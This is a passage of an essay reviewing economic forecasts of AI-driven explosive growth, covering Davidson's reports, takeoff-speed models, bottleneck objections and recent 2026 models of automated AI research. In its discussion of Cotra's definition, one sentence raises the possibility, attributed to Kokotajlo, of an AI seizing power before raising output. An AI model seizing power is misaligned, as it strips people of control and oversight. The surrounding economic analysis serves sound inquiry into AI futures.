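The coming decades should help to separate the explanations. If the world's research workforce stops growing and AI adds little to it, but frontier income still grows by 2 percent a year, that would be evidence against the semi-endogenous account. If growth slows instead, the size of the yearly increments would help distinguish the explanations. With φ at zero, constant research effort gives constant increments, as in the additive model, whereas with β at 3, a 20 percent rise in productivity would cut the increment by about 30 percent.

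A large increase in research by machines would be a more direct test. If a shortage of ordinary researchers had been limiting growth, productivity growth should rise as machine researchers multiply. If returns to research diminish as steeply as the pessimistic estimates suggest, a much larger research effort would bring only a modest rise. To tell the two apart, economists would have to measure how much research the machines do, and they already struggle to measure this for people. Official figures on research spending cover only part of innovation, and none exist for most years before the Second World War.

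## Explosive growth in the reports of 2020 and 2021

In 2020, Open Philanthropy wanted to know how soon AI might transform the world, so that it could weigh AI's risks against the other causes it funded. Ajeya Cotra, who worked there, wrote a draft report that defined transformative AI as AI that makes gross world product grow by about 20 to 30 percent a year, up to ten times the current rate. This definition led Open Philanthropy to take up the question of explosive growth. Cotra put the chance of such AI at about 50 percent by 2050 and 80 percent by 2100.

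Cotra's definition of transformative AI turns her forecast about AI into a forecast about growth. Anyone with strong evidence that the world economy will keep growing by about 3 percent a year until 2100 could reject her numbers without knowing anything about AI. Davidson looked for such evidence in his 2021 report and didn't find it. But under this definition, an AI that seized power before it raised output, as Kokotajlo feared, would not count as transformative until after the takeover, if at all.

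### What the standard forecasts assume

Nearly all economists who forecast output to 2100 expect income per person to grow by 1 to 3 percent a year. In most of the models that Davidson reviewed, frontier technology improves at a fixed rate taken from data since 1900. Others are purely statistical and let growth fluctuate around a constant average. In two of these, growth of 30 percent would be more than 25 standard deviations above the mean. That figure comes from the assumption that long-run growth is constant, and a model with that assumption would give a similar figure even if fitted to data that clearly showed growth accelerating.

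Christensen's 2018 survey of growth experts is better evidence, because experts can consider things that a model leaves out. On average they forecast growth of 2.1 percent a year, and none of them put the chance of average growth above 6 percent as high as 10 percent. But they rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10. Christensen showed them growth rates only for the 20th century, and didn't ask about extreme outcomes or mention AI. Davidson considered the survey the most compelling evidence for the conventional view, though he couldn't tell how much the experts had relied on the same models.

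### Three arguments for taking explosive growth seriously

The first argument extends Kremer's feedback loop. If a company could build robots that do any human job for less than a person costs, higher output could again lead to more labour, as it did when better harvests fed more children. Davidson argues that if this feedback accelerated growth before the demographic transition, we should by default expect it to do so again. The argument depends on that history, so Garfinkel's doubts about early acceleration count against it.

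The second argument starts from models that economists built to explain growth since 1900, so it doesn't depend on ancient data. It changes one assumption by letting capital replace labour. In the original models, capital can't sustain growth by itself because machines need people to run them. Davidson gives the example of a world that keeps making laptops. At first they make workers more productive, but eventually there is nobody left to use another one. AI that could also do the user's work would remove that limit.

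A cautious version of such a model shows how much automation this takes. Suppose that capital's exponent in production is 0.4, labour's is 0.5 and land's is 0.1, and that the number of workers stays constant. If machines take over a fraction f of labour's tasks, output grows at

(0.4 + 0.5f) / (0.6 − 0.5f)

times the rate at which technology improves capital. The table sets that rate at 1 percent a year.

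| Share of labour's tasks that machines do | Output growth per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.9% |
| 80% | 4.0% |
| 90% | 5.7% |
| 100% | 9.0% |

More than half of the increase comes from the last fifth of the tasks. That helps explain how a century of automation could leave growth roughly unchanged while complete automation would raise it. But 9 percent is still well short of explosive growth. Faster growth in this model would require technology to improve faster, and the model's rate of technological improvement does not depend on how much the economy spends on research.

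The third argument is for people who trust none of these models. Growth has risen enormously in the past, and if we don't know why, we can't be sure that it won't rise again. To estimate a date, Davidson built a simple model that takes the past changes in growth each time output rose by a certain factor and draws future changes from them at random. On average, the growth rate has risen by about 40 percent with each doubling of output. At that pace, growth takes nearly six and a half doublings to go from 3.5 to 30 percent. The first doubling lasts 20 years and each later one is shorter, so together they take about 62 years. Counting from 2020, that gives 2082, which is also the model's median date. When he gave recent periods more weight, the median moved to 2093, and the chance that growth never becomes explosive was 15 percent.

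The first two arguments differ mainly in their evidence. In both, growth accelerates when output can buy every important input. The third is a good reason not to assign explosive growth a probability near zero, but I wouldn't put much weight on 2082, since the 40 percent average comes mostly from centuries in which more output meant more births.

### Why steady growth needs fine tuning

The second argument is easier to make because growth theory doesn't strongly favour a constant rate. The growth rate stays constant only if the loss of easy discoveries exactly offsets the gains from better tools and knowledge. Hanson observed this balance within growth modes but didn't explain it. Davidson compares expecting such a balance to expecting an even match between a tennis player with a broken arm and an opponent with a broken leg.

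In the equation that Kremer took from Charles Jones, technology, A, grows at a rate proportional to A^(φ−1) when the number of researchers is fixed. Growth is constant only if φ, the measure of how far past discoveries help new ones, is exactly 1. If technology starts out growing by 2 percent a year, its growth rate after t years is

0.02 / (1 + (1 − φ) × 0.02 × t)

| φ | Technology growth after 100 years |
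|---|---|
| 1.5 | infinite |
| 1.1 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 0.9 | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% |
| −2 | 0.3% |

Other models depend on the same coincidence. In a 1962 model, workers become more productive as they get more capital, and growth is constant only if doubling capital per worker exactly doubles what each worker can do. Robert Solow said that expecting such luck requires believing in the tooth fairy. The economist Jakub Growiec later proved that a wide class of models needs some condition of this kind, although some of these conditions are well justified. For instance, building a second identical factory and staffing it in the same way should double output exactly.

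The table also shows a limit to this criticism. A φ slightly off 1 hardly matters over a century, so fine tuning alone doesn't imply that growth will soon change. But the criticism is stronger than this suggests, because nobody has a good reason to expect φ to be near 1, and estimates from American data put it at about −2. With φ that low, steady growth needs ever more researchers. Davidson therefore expects growth to slow this century unless AI prevents it, though he leaves about a 25 percent chance that frontier incomes keep growing by 2 percent a year for some reason theorists haven't identified.

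### When growth feeds on itself

Whether automation makes growth accelerate depends on a contest between two quantities. One is the importance of inputs that output can buy, and the other is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Davidson states the condition for a model in which people and capital both produce goods and both do research. In the simplest case, capital has the same exponent, α, in each. Ignoring wear and tear and holding the human workforce constant, we can derive the condition in three steps:

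- Capital's growth rate is proportional to output per unit of capital, which is A·K^(α−1). It rises if technology grows more than 1 − α times as fast as capital.
- Technology's growth rate is proportional to A^(φ−1)·K^α. It rises if technology grows less than α/(1 − φ) times as fast as capital.
- Both can rise together only if the second limit is above the first, which means

α / (1 − α) > 1 − φ

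With φ at −2, the right side is 3. Capital's share of income is about 40 percent, which makes the left side 0.67, so growth today doesn't accelerate on its own. It would if capital's share rose above 75 percent in both production and research. If machines did all the work and land kept a 10 percent share, the left side would be 9, three times the required value. If capital then grew by 10 percent a year and technology by 2 percent, both rates would rise, even if ideas became harder to find as steeply as the American estimates suggest.

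Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production alone would dramatically raise growth, because machines could then make more machines. If only research is automated, human workers still limit how much the economy can produce and invest. Growth then accelerates only if φ is above zero, which it does not seem to be for the economy as a whole. But Davidson cites estimates of 0.8 for computer hardware and 0.85 for machine-learning software. If those are right, automating research could make progress accelerate in these two fields, even though it would not do so for research in general. The models of 2025 and 2026 mostly build on this possibility.

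### What 30 percent growth would take

When capital does all the work and land doesn't matter, growth follows a very simple rule:

growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Replacing every worker with machines does not by itself make growth explosive. Suppose that people invest 25 percent of output, every $3 of capital produces $1 of output a year, and 5 percent of capital wears out annually. Growth is then 25 percent of one third, minus 5 percent, or about 3.3 percent a year. Today's capital has people working with it, so machines working alone would have to be good just to match its output.

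More saving would not be enough either, because growth would reach only 28 percent even if people invested everything they produced. At the original saving rate, 30 percent growth requires each dollar of capital to produce $1.40 a year instead of 33 cents, a 4.2-fold rise. A machine that costs $50,000 and does $70,000 worth of work a year would be productive enough. Cheaper chips and robots lower the cost, and more capable AI raises the value of the work. But the average across the whole economy has to reach $1.40, and the value of each machine's work falls as more machines do the same work.

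If technology improved by a steady 1.1 percent a year, the 4.2-fold rise would take about 130 years. But machines would also do the research, so research effort would grow with the stock of capital. With φ at −2 and technology initially improving by the same 1.1 percent a year, output growth reaches 30 percent after about 60 years. It takes about 35 years if technology initially improves by 5 percent a year, perhaps because the first machine researchers greatly enlarge the research workforce. In both cases, growth rises slowly for decades before it rises rapidly.

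These times roughly match the few decades that Davidson saw in the growth models, so he asked whether sufficient AI would arrive by 2080 rather than by 2100. He considered this conservative and privately expected such AI to bring explosive growth within years. Reaching explosive growth that fast would require a large, early jump in output per dollar of capital.

### Davidson's odds

The report's main estimate is a more than 10 percent chance of explosive growth by 2100. This is the product of two lower bounds, 30 percent for sufficiently advanced AI arriving in time and one third for explosive growth if it does.

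The appendix gives Davidson's best guesses, which are higher. As a rough standard for sufficient AI, he used a "virtual worker" that can do anything a top professional could do remotely, since he thought such an AI would soon produce the necessary robots. He put the chance of such an AI by 2080 at about 45 percent. This is a weighted average of three estimates, which were 50 percent from his reading of Cotra's estimates of the computing power required, 45 percent from surveys of AI researchers, and 15 percent from his own study of how long comparable technologies took. He gave Cotra's framework 70 percent of the weight.

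He estimated the second factor at 60 percent. He gave an 80 percent chance that AI workers would tend to make growth explosive, mostly because he trusted models in which ideas drive growth, and a 75 percent chance that no unforeseen bottleneck would stop them. Multiplying 45 percent by 60 percent gives 27 percent, and he raised this to about 30 percent to allow for other causes, such as emulated brains. The other outcomes are for income per person.

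| Outcome by 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Explosive growth, above 30% a year for at least ten years | about 30% |
| A lesser acceleration, to above 5% for at least twenty years | about 8% |
| Growth stays between 1.5% and 5% | about 25% |
| Growth slows to below 1.5% | about 40% |

Davidson wrote that on another day he might put the probability of explosive growth as low as 15 percent or as high as 60. He considered a slowdown the most likely single outcome. The report's firmest claim is that nobody should confidently rule out either extreme, so its reputation as a case for explosive growth doesn't fit it well.

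### How the two factors look in late 2026

The first factor now looks much too low. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says that AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, and expects AI to automate most, and possibly all, of AI research and development within a few years. A virtual worker would also have to do every other remote job, but Davidson's estimate allowed until 2080 for that.

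If the first factor were raised to 90 percent and the second stayed at one third, the lower bound on the probability of explosive growth would be 30 percent. With Davidson's best guess of 60 percent for the second factor, the result would be 54 percent.

Progress in AI is much weaker evidence about the second factor, which assumes that the AI already exists. A model that writes better code is not evidence that power stations, mines and factories can grow by 30 percent a year, or that governments will let them. Recent progress mainly affects this factor by allowing more time. If sufficient AI arrives around 2030, growth has seventy years to build up, long enough even for the 60-year path above. Davidson admitted that he had done very little research on unforeseen bottlenecks. That gap mattered less in 2021, because he thought the AI would probably not arrive in time.

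### How long the transition would take

The 2021 report mostly took advanced AI as given and examined what would follow. In 2023 Open Philanthropy published a second report by the same author, which included the development of AI in the growth model. It examines how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20 percent of the world's cognitive work, weighted by its economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of it.

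The calculation uses a distance and a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute the stronger AI needs in training. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. The best guess is 10,000 times as much, but anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible. The speed is how fast effective compute grows, which depends on spending, chip prices and algorithms. If it grows about threefold a year, it takes about eight years to grow 10,000-fold.

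In a fuller simulation, which includes some delays in human investment, takeoff lasts about twelve years, or five if AI helps with the research. Across many runs with different assumptions, the median was about three years, and four-fifths of the runs fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The largest change from the 2021 report is that partial automation matters, because AI that does a fifth of the work already speeds up research on the AI that will do the rest.

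In the model, output does not depend on AI's abilities alone. According to the full *Takeoff speeds report*, if the stock of machinery and the level of technology stayed fixed, even unlimited cognitive labour would raise GDP only about fourfold, because thinking cannot replace physical inputs such as the bricks in a house. In the report's comparison, each doubling of world output between 1100 and 1913 was two to three times as fast as the one before, but since 1913 none has been even twice as fast. The report's best guess was that a couple of future doublings would be three or four times as fast as the one before, close to the dividing line in Christiano's four-year doubling test, and that the ratio would then settle just below two. It put the chance of a ratio above eight, which would clearly fail the test, at more than 20 percent.

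### Reviewing the case and modelling investment

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for and against explosive growth rather than making another forecast. They judged most of the objections unlikely to be decisive and concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but that high confidence was unwarranted. They left open how strictly governments would regulate AI, how much physical inputs would limit production, how valuable superhuman abilities would be, and how fast automation could proceed. Only the last is mainly about AI. Their conclusion is close to Davidson's, though they were more explicit that the uncertainty lies in the second factor.

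The GATE model (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, has investors decide how much to spend on chips and other capital by weighing future returns against consumption today, whereas people in the worked example above save 25 percent of output whatever happens. GATE also makes rapid building more expensive than gradual building. This brings back Hanson's 1998 question of whether people would save enough to finance very fast growth. Planned Obsolescence notes that GATE, like Christiano, measures takeoff by economic output.

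### The feedback inside AI research

More recent work looks at the fields that produce AI rather than the whole economy. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI can write better AI software, design better chips, or help build more chip factories. Forethought gives the software loop about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, chip design 65 percent and chip production 80 percent. The most powerful loops are also the slowest, because they need laboratories and factories. AI progress is therefore more likely to accelerate at some point than to accelerate within months.

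*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) joins such loops into a network in which research in one field makes research in others more productive. As in 2021, growth explodes if the feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, but this may take much less automation. The simple 2021 condition required capital to earn over 75 percent of income in both production and research. In the 2026 paper's simulation, which is matched to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors produces infinite growth within six years.

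Most of the difference comes from where the automation happens. The 2021 condition was based on the steep diminishing returns of American research as a whole, whereas returns in software and hardware seem to diminish much more slowly. The new result therefore depends heavily on estimates for two young fields, and on whether those estimates still hold when progress is many times faster than in the data. Davidson and colleagues add that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough.

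The philosopher Toby Ord shows the core of these models in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If AI does all the research, the amount of research labour is the number of chips multiplied by how efficiently the software uses them. Better software therefore means more researchers, who write better software. With the number of chips fixed, efficiency follows a hyperbola whose scale exponent is

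B = λ − (1 − φ)

where λ again measures how much additional researchers contribute. If λ is 1 and φ is 0.85, then B is 0.85, and each doubling of efficiency takes 55 percent as long as the last. If the first takes a year, all the rest fit into the following fifteen months. If λ is only 0.5, they take more than three and a half years.

One of Ord's two problems with such results is that the equations describe cheaper AI labour rather than more intelligent AI, so they leave out much of what people mean by an intelligence explosion. This could make the models' estimates too conservative, since an AI could become both cheaper and more intelligent.

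The second problem is that the equations let each improvement take effect at once, which makes the projected growth too fast. A new AI system takes time to design, train and test. If one round of improvement takes at least a month, there can be at most twelve rounds in a year, and output stays finite however large each gain is. Growth could still be faster than exponential if each round brought a larger proportional gain than the last. But output could reach infinity in a finite time, as it does on the hyperbola, only if the length of a round shrank rapidly towards zero.

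Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions the assumption that λ is constant. In standard models, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion. But researchers help only if they can divide the work into separate tasks and recombine the results, and some experiments have to wait for others. Epoch AI still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but it finds that the usual empirical case for one is weaker without a constant λ. Existing estimates of λ come from human research teams, which have never grown a thousandfold in a few years.

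## Bottlenecks and other objections from economists

Economists who doubt that growth will explode mostly accept that it would speed up if machines did all the work. But they expect machines to leave some work undone, and argue that this work would limit how fast the economy grows. Hanson warned about lagging inputs in 1998. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, put the idea into a growth model with automation, and later critics have mostly started from that model.

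The idea goes back to the economist William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Farming is the usual example. In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine. But as farming became more productive, corn became cheap and agriculture fell from about half of output to a couple of percent, so further improvements in farming hardly affect total output.

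### When slow tasks set the pace

Suppose that producing anything takes many equally important tasks, each with an output of 1 at the start. How much a fast task can make up for a slow one depends on the elasticity of substitution. If it is 0.5, total output is

Y = 1 / (average of 1/y over all tasks)

where y is the output of a single task. If AI makes half of the tasks ten times as productive, the average of 1/y is 0.55 and total output is 1.82. If those tasks become a hundred times as productive, output is 1.98. With unlimited productivity it is 2. More than four-fifths of the possible gain comes from the first tenfold improvement, and after that it hardly matters how good the AI gets at the tasks it already does.

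If productivity becomes unlimited in a fraction f of tasks, output rises to 1/(1 − f) times its original level. It doubles if f is 50 percent and rises tenfold if f is 90 percent. Spread over ten years, that adds about 7 percent growth a year in the first case and 26 percent in the second. With ordinary growth of 3 percent on top, the second economy grows by just under 30 percent a year, slightly below Davidson's 30 percent threshold for explosive growth. If the same automation takes thirty years, it adds only about 2 or 8 percent a year.

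In these figures, the number of people doing each remaining task stays constant. If everyone whose work was automated could move to the remaining tasks, automating half the tasks would double the number of people on each of the others, and output would rise fourfold instead of twofold. Automating 90 percent would raise it a hundredfold. Retraining takes years and not everyone can do every job, so the increase would probably fall between these two cases.

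The elasticity matters just as much. Ben Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, debated this with Davidson while reviewing the 2021 report on explosive growth. Jones calculated that unlimited productivity in half of all tasks would raise income per person by only 50 percent. Davidson used an elasticity of two-thirds, which he took to be standard, and got a fourfold increase. Jones's figure implies an elasticity of about 0.37.

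| Elasticity of substitution | Output after unlimited productivity in half of tasks | In 90 percent of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 1.5 times | 3.9 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times | 1 billion times |

Nobody has measured this elasticity in an economy where half of the work costs nothing. Existing estimates come from much smaller changes in relative prices, so neither man's number deserves much confidence.

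The share of tasks that AI can do may also rise over time. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year produces steady growth. Automating 2 percent of them a year gives growth of about 2 percent, and automating 23 percent gives growth of 30 percent. Davidson points out that growth can accelerate even if automation is never complete. In his example, the automated share rises from zero to 50, 80 and then 95 percent in successive years. In the formula above, output then grows by a factor of 2, then 2.5, then 4.

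A task that machines can never do eventually stops this process. But if such tasks make up 1 percent of the total, output can still rise a hundredfold first, which takes nearly 18 years at 30 percent a year. The bottleneck argument therefore rules out infinite output, but it is a much weaker objection to a decade or two of explosive growth. Its strength depends on how many tasks cannot be automated and for how long.

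### Ben Jones's review

Ben Jones thought 30 percent growth very unlikely, for several reasons besides the elasticity. For one, he disputed Davidson's argument that since growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent, another tenfold rise was conceivable. Jones answered that the ratio depends entirely on the ancient growth rate. If that rate was 0.03 percent, growth has already risen a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. He argued that history reliably shows only that growth can increase by about 3 percentage points.

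Davidson agreed that this weakened his argument but imagined economists having the same discussion in 1600. A cautious economist would have said that growth had only ever increased by 0.3 percentage points, and would have been wrong about what came next. This analogy is a fair answer to someone who rules out 30 percent growth because it has never happened, but it gives no reason to expect such growth.

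Jones also pointed out that 25 years of 30 percent growth would make income per person about 700 times higher, whereas Americans today are only about 100 times richer than people at the edge of starvation. Davidson replied that much of humanity's technical progress had gone into feeding more people rather than making each one richer, and Jones accepted that his comparison was overstated.

A less familiar argument in the review is that automating a task does not mean more machines will improve the result. Self-driving cars replace the driver, but doubling the number of cars gets nobody to work faster and may cause traffic jams. Making travel much more productive would require inventing a much faster vehicle. Jones thought the same was true of mending a broken bone or eating a nice meal. This is a problem for explosive-growth models, which usually assume that more capital means more of everything.

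Much therefore depends on invention, where Jones expected experiments to be the bottleneck. Many theories can fit the same facts, and only new facts can decide between them. If an AI needs a larger particle collider to test its ideas, it has to wait for one to be built. Davidson's report lists physical experiments among the limits that might prevent explosive growth, along with regulation, the supply of materials and the time people need to adjust. He answers them all together, arguing that the incentive to remove any bottleneck would be enormous and noting that China has grown by nearly 10 percent a year for decades, some businesses grow by 30 percent, and bacteria multiply far faster than that.

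These examples show that complicated systems can grow quickly, but they don't show how to shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. AI researchers could choose experiments better and run many at once, but that helps less when each result determines what to try next. This objection has the least complete answer of any in the review.

The two agreed more about politics. Jones expected pilots, doctors and unionised government workers to resist being replaced, as workers already do at ordinary growth rates. Davidson suggested that AI could do most of the work while a licensed person approved it. Jones replied that the licensed person would then be the bottleneck. Davidson granted that politics could delay explosive growth significantly, but argued that it could not prevent it permanently, because a single region that allowed full automation would outgrow the rest, and others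 would copy it or be left behind.

That argument works only if a region has enough energy, materials and security to go ahead on its own and its neighbours don't stop it. Regulation is already a serious obstacle in some of the largest industries. The economist Eli Dourado, in an essay discussed in *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, argued that growth depends on housing, energy, transport and health care, where rules hold back technology that already exists. A reader conceded that better technology alone is no reason to predict faster growth, and instead cited Davidson's argument about capital replacing labour.

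Davidson also suggested a route to very high output that needs few new inventions. Some people already consume more than $1 million a year, about a hundred times the world average of roughly $10,000. If everyone reached that level within 18 years, output would grow by about 30 percent a year. Jones considered this a different theory. He argued that most countries are poor because of weak property rights, corruption or conflict, not because the technology they need is missing, and said he had seen no account of how AI would solve those problems. Davidson answered that a shortage of skills explains part of the income gap, and that AI could supply them.

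By the end, Jones and Davidson had moved closer on how long such growth could last. Jones said that 30 percent annual growth for a limited period, such as a decade, seemed more plausible to him than sustained growth at that rate, which would multiply income 250-billion-fold in a century. Davidson agreed that such growth becomes less plausible the longer it lasts.

### Whether people would want the output

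The growth economist Dietrich Vollrath, another reviewer, asked what people would do if productivity exploded. Davidson had asked reviewers to suppose that AI could replace humans in every task. Even then, Vollrath put the chance of explosive growth at about 20 percent for productivity and practically zero for output.

He distinguished the two because people can use higher productivity to work less. Suppose productivity grows by 30 percent a year and a third of that growth reaches wages. Real wages then double about every seven years, so someone who starts work at 21 earns four times as much by 35 and could retire. If people cut back their work as fast as productivity rises, output does not grow. Davidson replied that this matters less if machines also produce the goods, since output would no longer depend on how many hours people work. Vollrath accepted that in principle but thought people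 might also stop accumulating machines, because a family can use only so many robot servants.

His other argument was about demand. As refrigerators became cheaper, people still bought only one and spent the savings on holidays, surgery or education. If productivity doubles every year for some products and stays flat for others, spending shifts towards the latter and overall growth falls towards zero. A critic of Epoch AI's GATE model has pointed out that it excludes this effect by construction, because the different production tasks it models all go into what is effectively a single consumer good.

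Davidson gave Vollrath two reasons why demand would not run out soon. Average world income was about a sixth of the American level, so billions of people still wanted goods such as refrigerators. And some wants, such as better health or more military power than a rival, may have no limit. Vollrath conceded both points. He remained sure that productivity would reach a ceiling, but he was open to a ceiling of 100 or even 1,000 times today's level.

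Another reviewer estimated when that might matter. He assumed that no one could consume more than $4 billion a year, roughly what Bill Gates's fortune had gained in a year. At 30 percent growth, average world income would reach that level in 46 years. By this calculation, explosive growth could last a few decades before a lack of demand perhaps ended it.

People may also prefer humans to do certain work, such as caring for the sick, leading a church or playing professional sport. Davidson took seriously the possibility that this preference might keep some tasks from ever being automated. He doubted that it would prevent explosive growth, because not everyone shares it and a group without it could grow much faster. For the preference to hold back the whole economy, spending on carers and priests would also have to approach 100 percent of income, but he thought governments would keep spending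 on weapons and resources rather than give up power to their rivals. Other output could also grow explosively for some time before human carers took up most of GDP.

Korinek, in *Comments on GWP Growth*, raised almost the opposite possibility, that AI might take off without a matching rise in GDP. He imagined humans on one island selling oil to AIs on another, whose economy nearly doubles every year. The humans receive AI services in return, but these make up only a small part of what they consume, and oil becomes more expensive because the AIs want it too. Human GDP rises only modestly. Korinek called this one of his central scenarios. If he is right, Vollrath could be correct about GDP even as AI transforms the economy more than anything before it.

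### Nordhaus's tests

Economists can look for consequences of the bottleneck argument in official statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) reduced the question to whether computers and software can easily replace other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution in production is above 1, spending shifts towards information capital (computers, software and similar equipment). That capital improves quickly, so growth accelerates without limit. If the elasticity is below 1, even extremely fast progress in computing eventually stops mattering.

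In his simulation, the elasticity is 1.25, the number of workers is constant and capital becomes 10 percent more productive each year. Growth rises slowly for decades and goes "off the charts" after about 70 years. It passes 20 percent a year, his threshold for a singularity, around the time capital's share of income passes 80 percent. Wages also rise rapidly, although workers receive a shrinking share of income.

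Nordhaus first tested the demand side, using data on American consumer spending on 89 kinds of goods and services since 1929. Those whose prices fell fastest took a slightly shrinking share of spending, as Baumol and Vollrath would expect, but this slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. He then ran six tests on the production side, with data up to about 2015. In July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updated three of these six tests and added other indicators.

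| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Unclear, the estimates are close to 1 | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth rises | No, it peaked in the 1950s | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, but reaches 80% only around 2100 | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | No | Not tracked |
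| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Yes, but more than a century from 80% | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
| Unmeasured gains show up outside the IT industry | No | Not tracked |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Davidson counted seven tests in the published version of Nordhaus's article (2021) and accepted them as evidence against explosive growth before 2040, but they hardly changed his view of the years from 2050 to 2100. He thought the tests might give little warning because machine learning was still too small to affect national statistics. A commenter in a discussion of the tests headed *Are we approaching the singularity* agreed that they counted against an early singularity, but added that even one a hundred years away would be among the most important facts about the future.

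The Stanford researchers dropped the capital-output test partly because they doubt Nordhaus's prediction that capital would grow faster than output before a singularity. They expect the ratio of capital to output to fall eventually, because each machine would have to produce much more. The earlier calculation for 30 percent growth is consistent with this, since it required output per dollar of capital to rise fourfold.

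Of the 12 indicators in the July update, two gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The neutral ones included growth in output and productivity, and total energy use. Real interest rates had moved from neutral to mild since an earlier version of the tracker. That fits the theory, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, which pushes rates up, but rates rise for many other reasons too.

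Six positive indicators out of 12 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Stanford compares each indicator with a range of outcomes simulated from data up to 2019, and counts anything in the top fifth as at least mild evidence. Two or three of the 12 would qualify by chance alone. The indicators also overlap, since three of them measure software or computing equipment. And the simulations assume that trends went flat after 2010, so an old trend that continues counts as evidence. The two strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, both began rising long before modern AI.

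The evidence on income shares is also disputed. Haver Analytics, an economic data company, found no decline in labour's share more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release when it excluded taxes such as customs duties, which no producer receives as income. Stanford's own summary reports no decisive evidence of a transformation.

### Clancy, Acemoglu and Thorstad

In 2023 Asterisk magazine published a debate between the innovation economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote Epoch AI's review of explosive growth. Clancy argued that inventions have to pass through laboratories, regulators and businesses before they raise output, and that a century of automation had left growth roughly constant. Besiroglu answered that earlier machines had automated particular tasks and still needed people, whereas AI could add to the supply of workers itself. He has also defended that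 case in *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. The two were largely arguing about different degrees of automation, since Clancy drew on the history of economies that still needed people, while Besiroglu's models describe an economy that doesn't need them.

The best-known low estimate of AI's effect on productivity comes from Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI would raise productivity by a total of 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percent a year. To get this figure, he multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would take over or assist in that period by the average cost saving on those tasks. About 20 percent of tasks looked exposed to AI, and he judged that using AI would be profitable in 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks, with an average saving of about 14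 percent.

The formula is sound for small changes, but the accuracy of its result depends on the inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel soon used the same method with other published estimates of exposure and savings. Their median was 0.68 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's figure, although Aghion also helped develop the bottleneck model. Acemoglu took his estimates of savings from early studies of chatbots helping people to write or answer customers. He also left out any effect of AI on research, which is the starting point for most forecasts of explosive growth. His estimate describes a decade of modest AI tools and is of little use for predicting the effects of machines that could replace whole workers.

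The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputed a stronger claim, that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In Nick Bostrom's version, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad argued that such extraordinary growth needs extraordinary evidence, and that showing it is possible is not enough. He set aside weaker claims about economic growth, which he considered contentious but worth taking seriously.

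Davidson answers such demands by noting that growth has risen far above its past range before. That answer works for economic output, but it helps Bostrom less because nobody has a comparable record of growth in intelligence.

Thorstad's other main argument was that ideas get harder to find. New drugs per billion dollars of research fell from more than 40 in the 1950s to fewer than one in the 2000s. For computer chips, he cited Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while capacity kept doubling about every two years.

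The chip figures support the case against Thorstad more than they support his own. Capacity doubled more than 21 times in those 43 years, so an 18-fold fall in research productivity means that each doubling needed only about 14 percent more research effort than the last. In the notation of the growth models, φ is about 0.8, the value that Davidson cites for computer hardware. If AI did the research and each doubling of capacity doubled the number of AI researchers, research effort would grow much faster than the difficulty. The drug figures and the estimates for the economy as a whole are better evidence for Thorstad's argument. Diminishing returns are therefore a stronger objection to explosive growth in medicine, where trials also take years, than to rapid progress in computing.

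### Weak links in 2026

Economists have recently tried to measure how long bottlenecks would hold growth back. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the slow tasks "weak links". They estimated from American data how past automation had contributed to growth, then built the results into a model in which machines gradually take over the production of both goods and ideas. In the model, growth accelerates for 75 years, but so slowly that output is only 4 percent higher in 2040, and 19 percent higher in 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration.

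Jones and Tonetti's model describes a very different future from the 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in which output can become infinite within six years. Both models let automation speed up research. But Jones and Tonetti base the pace of automation on the past, when engineers had to design a machine for each new task, while the 2026 paper starts with software research fully automated and uses the rapid progress of recent AI. Projecting from the past would underestimate the pace if general-purpose AI can learn new tasks without separate machinery for each, and projecting from trends in AI research would overestimate it if AI's strengths in software don't carry over to building sites and hospitals.

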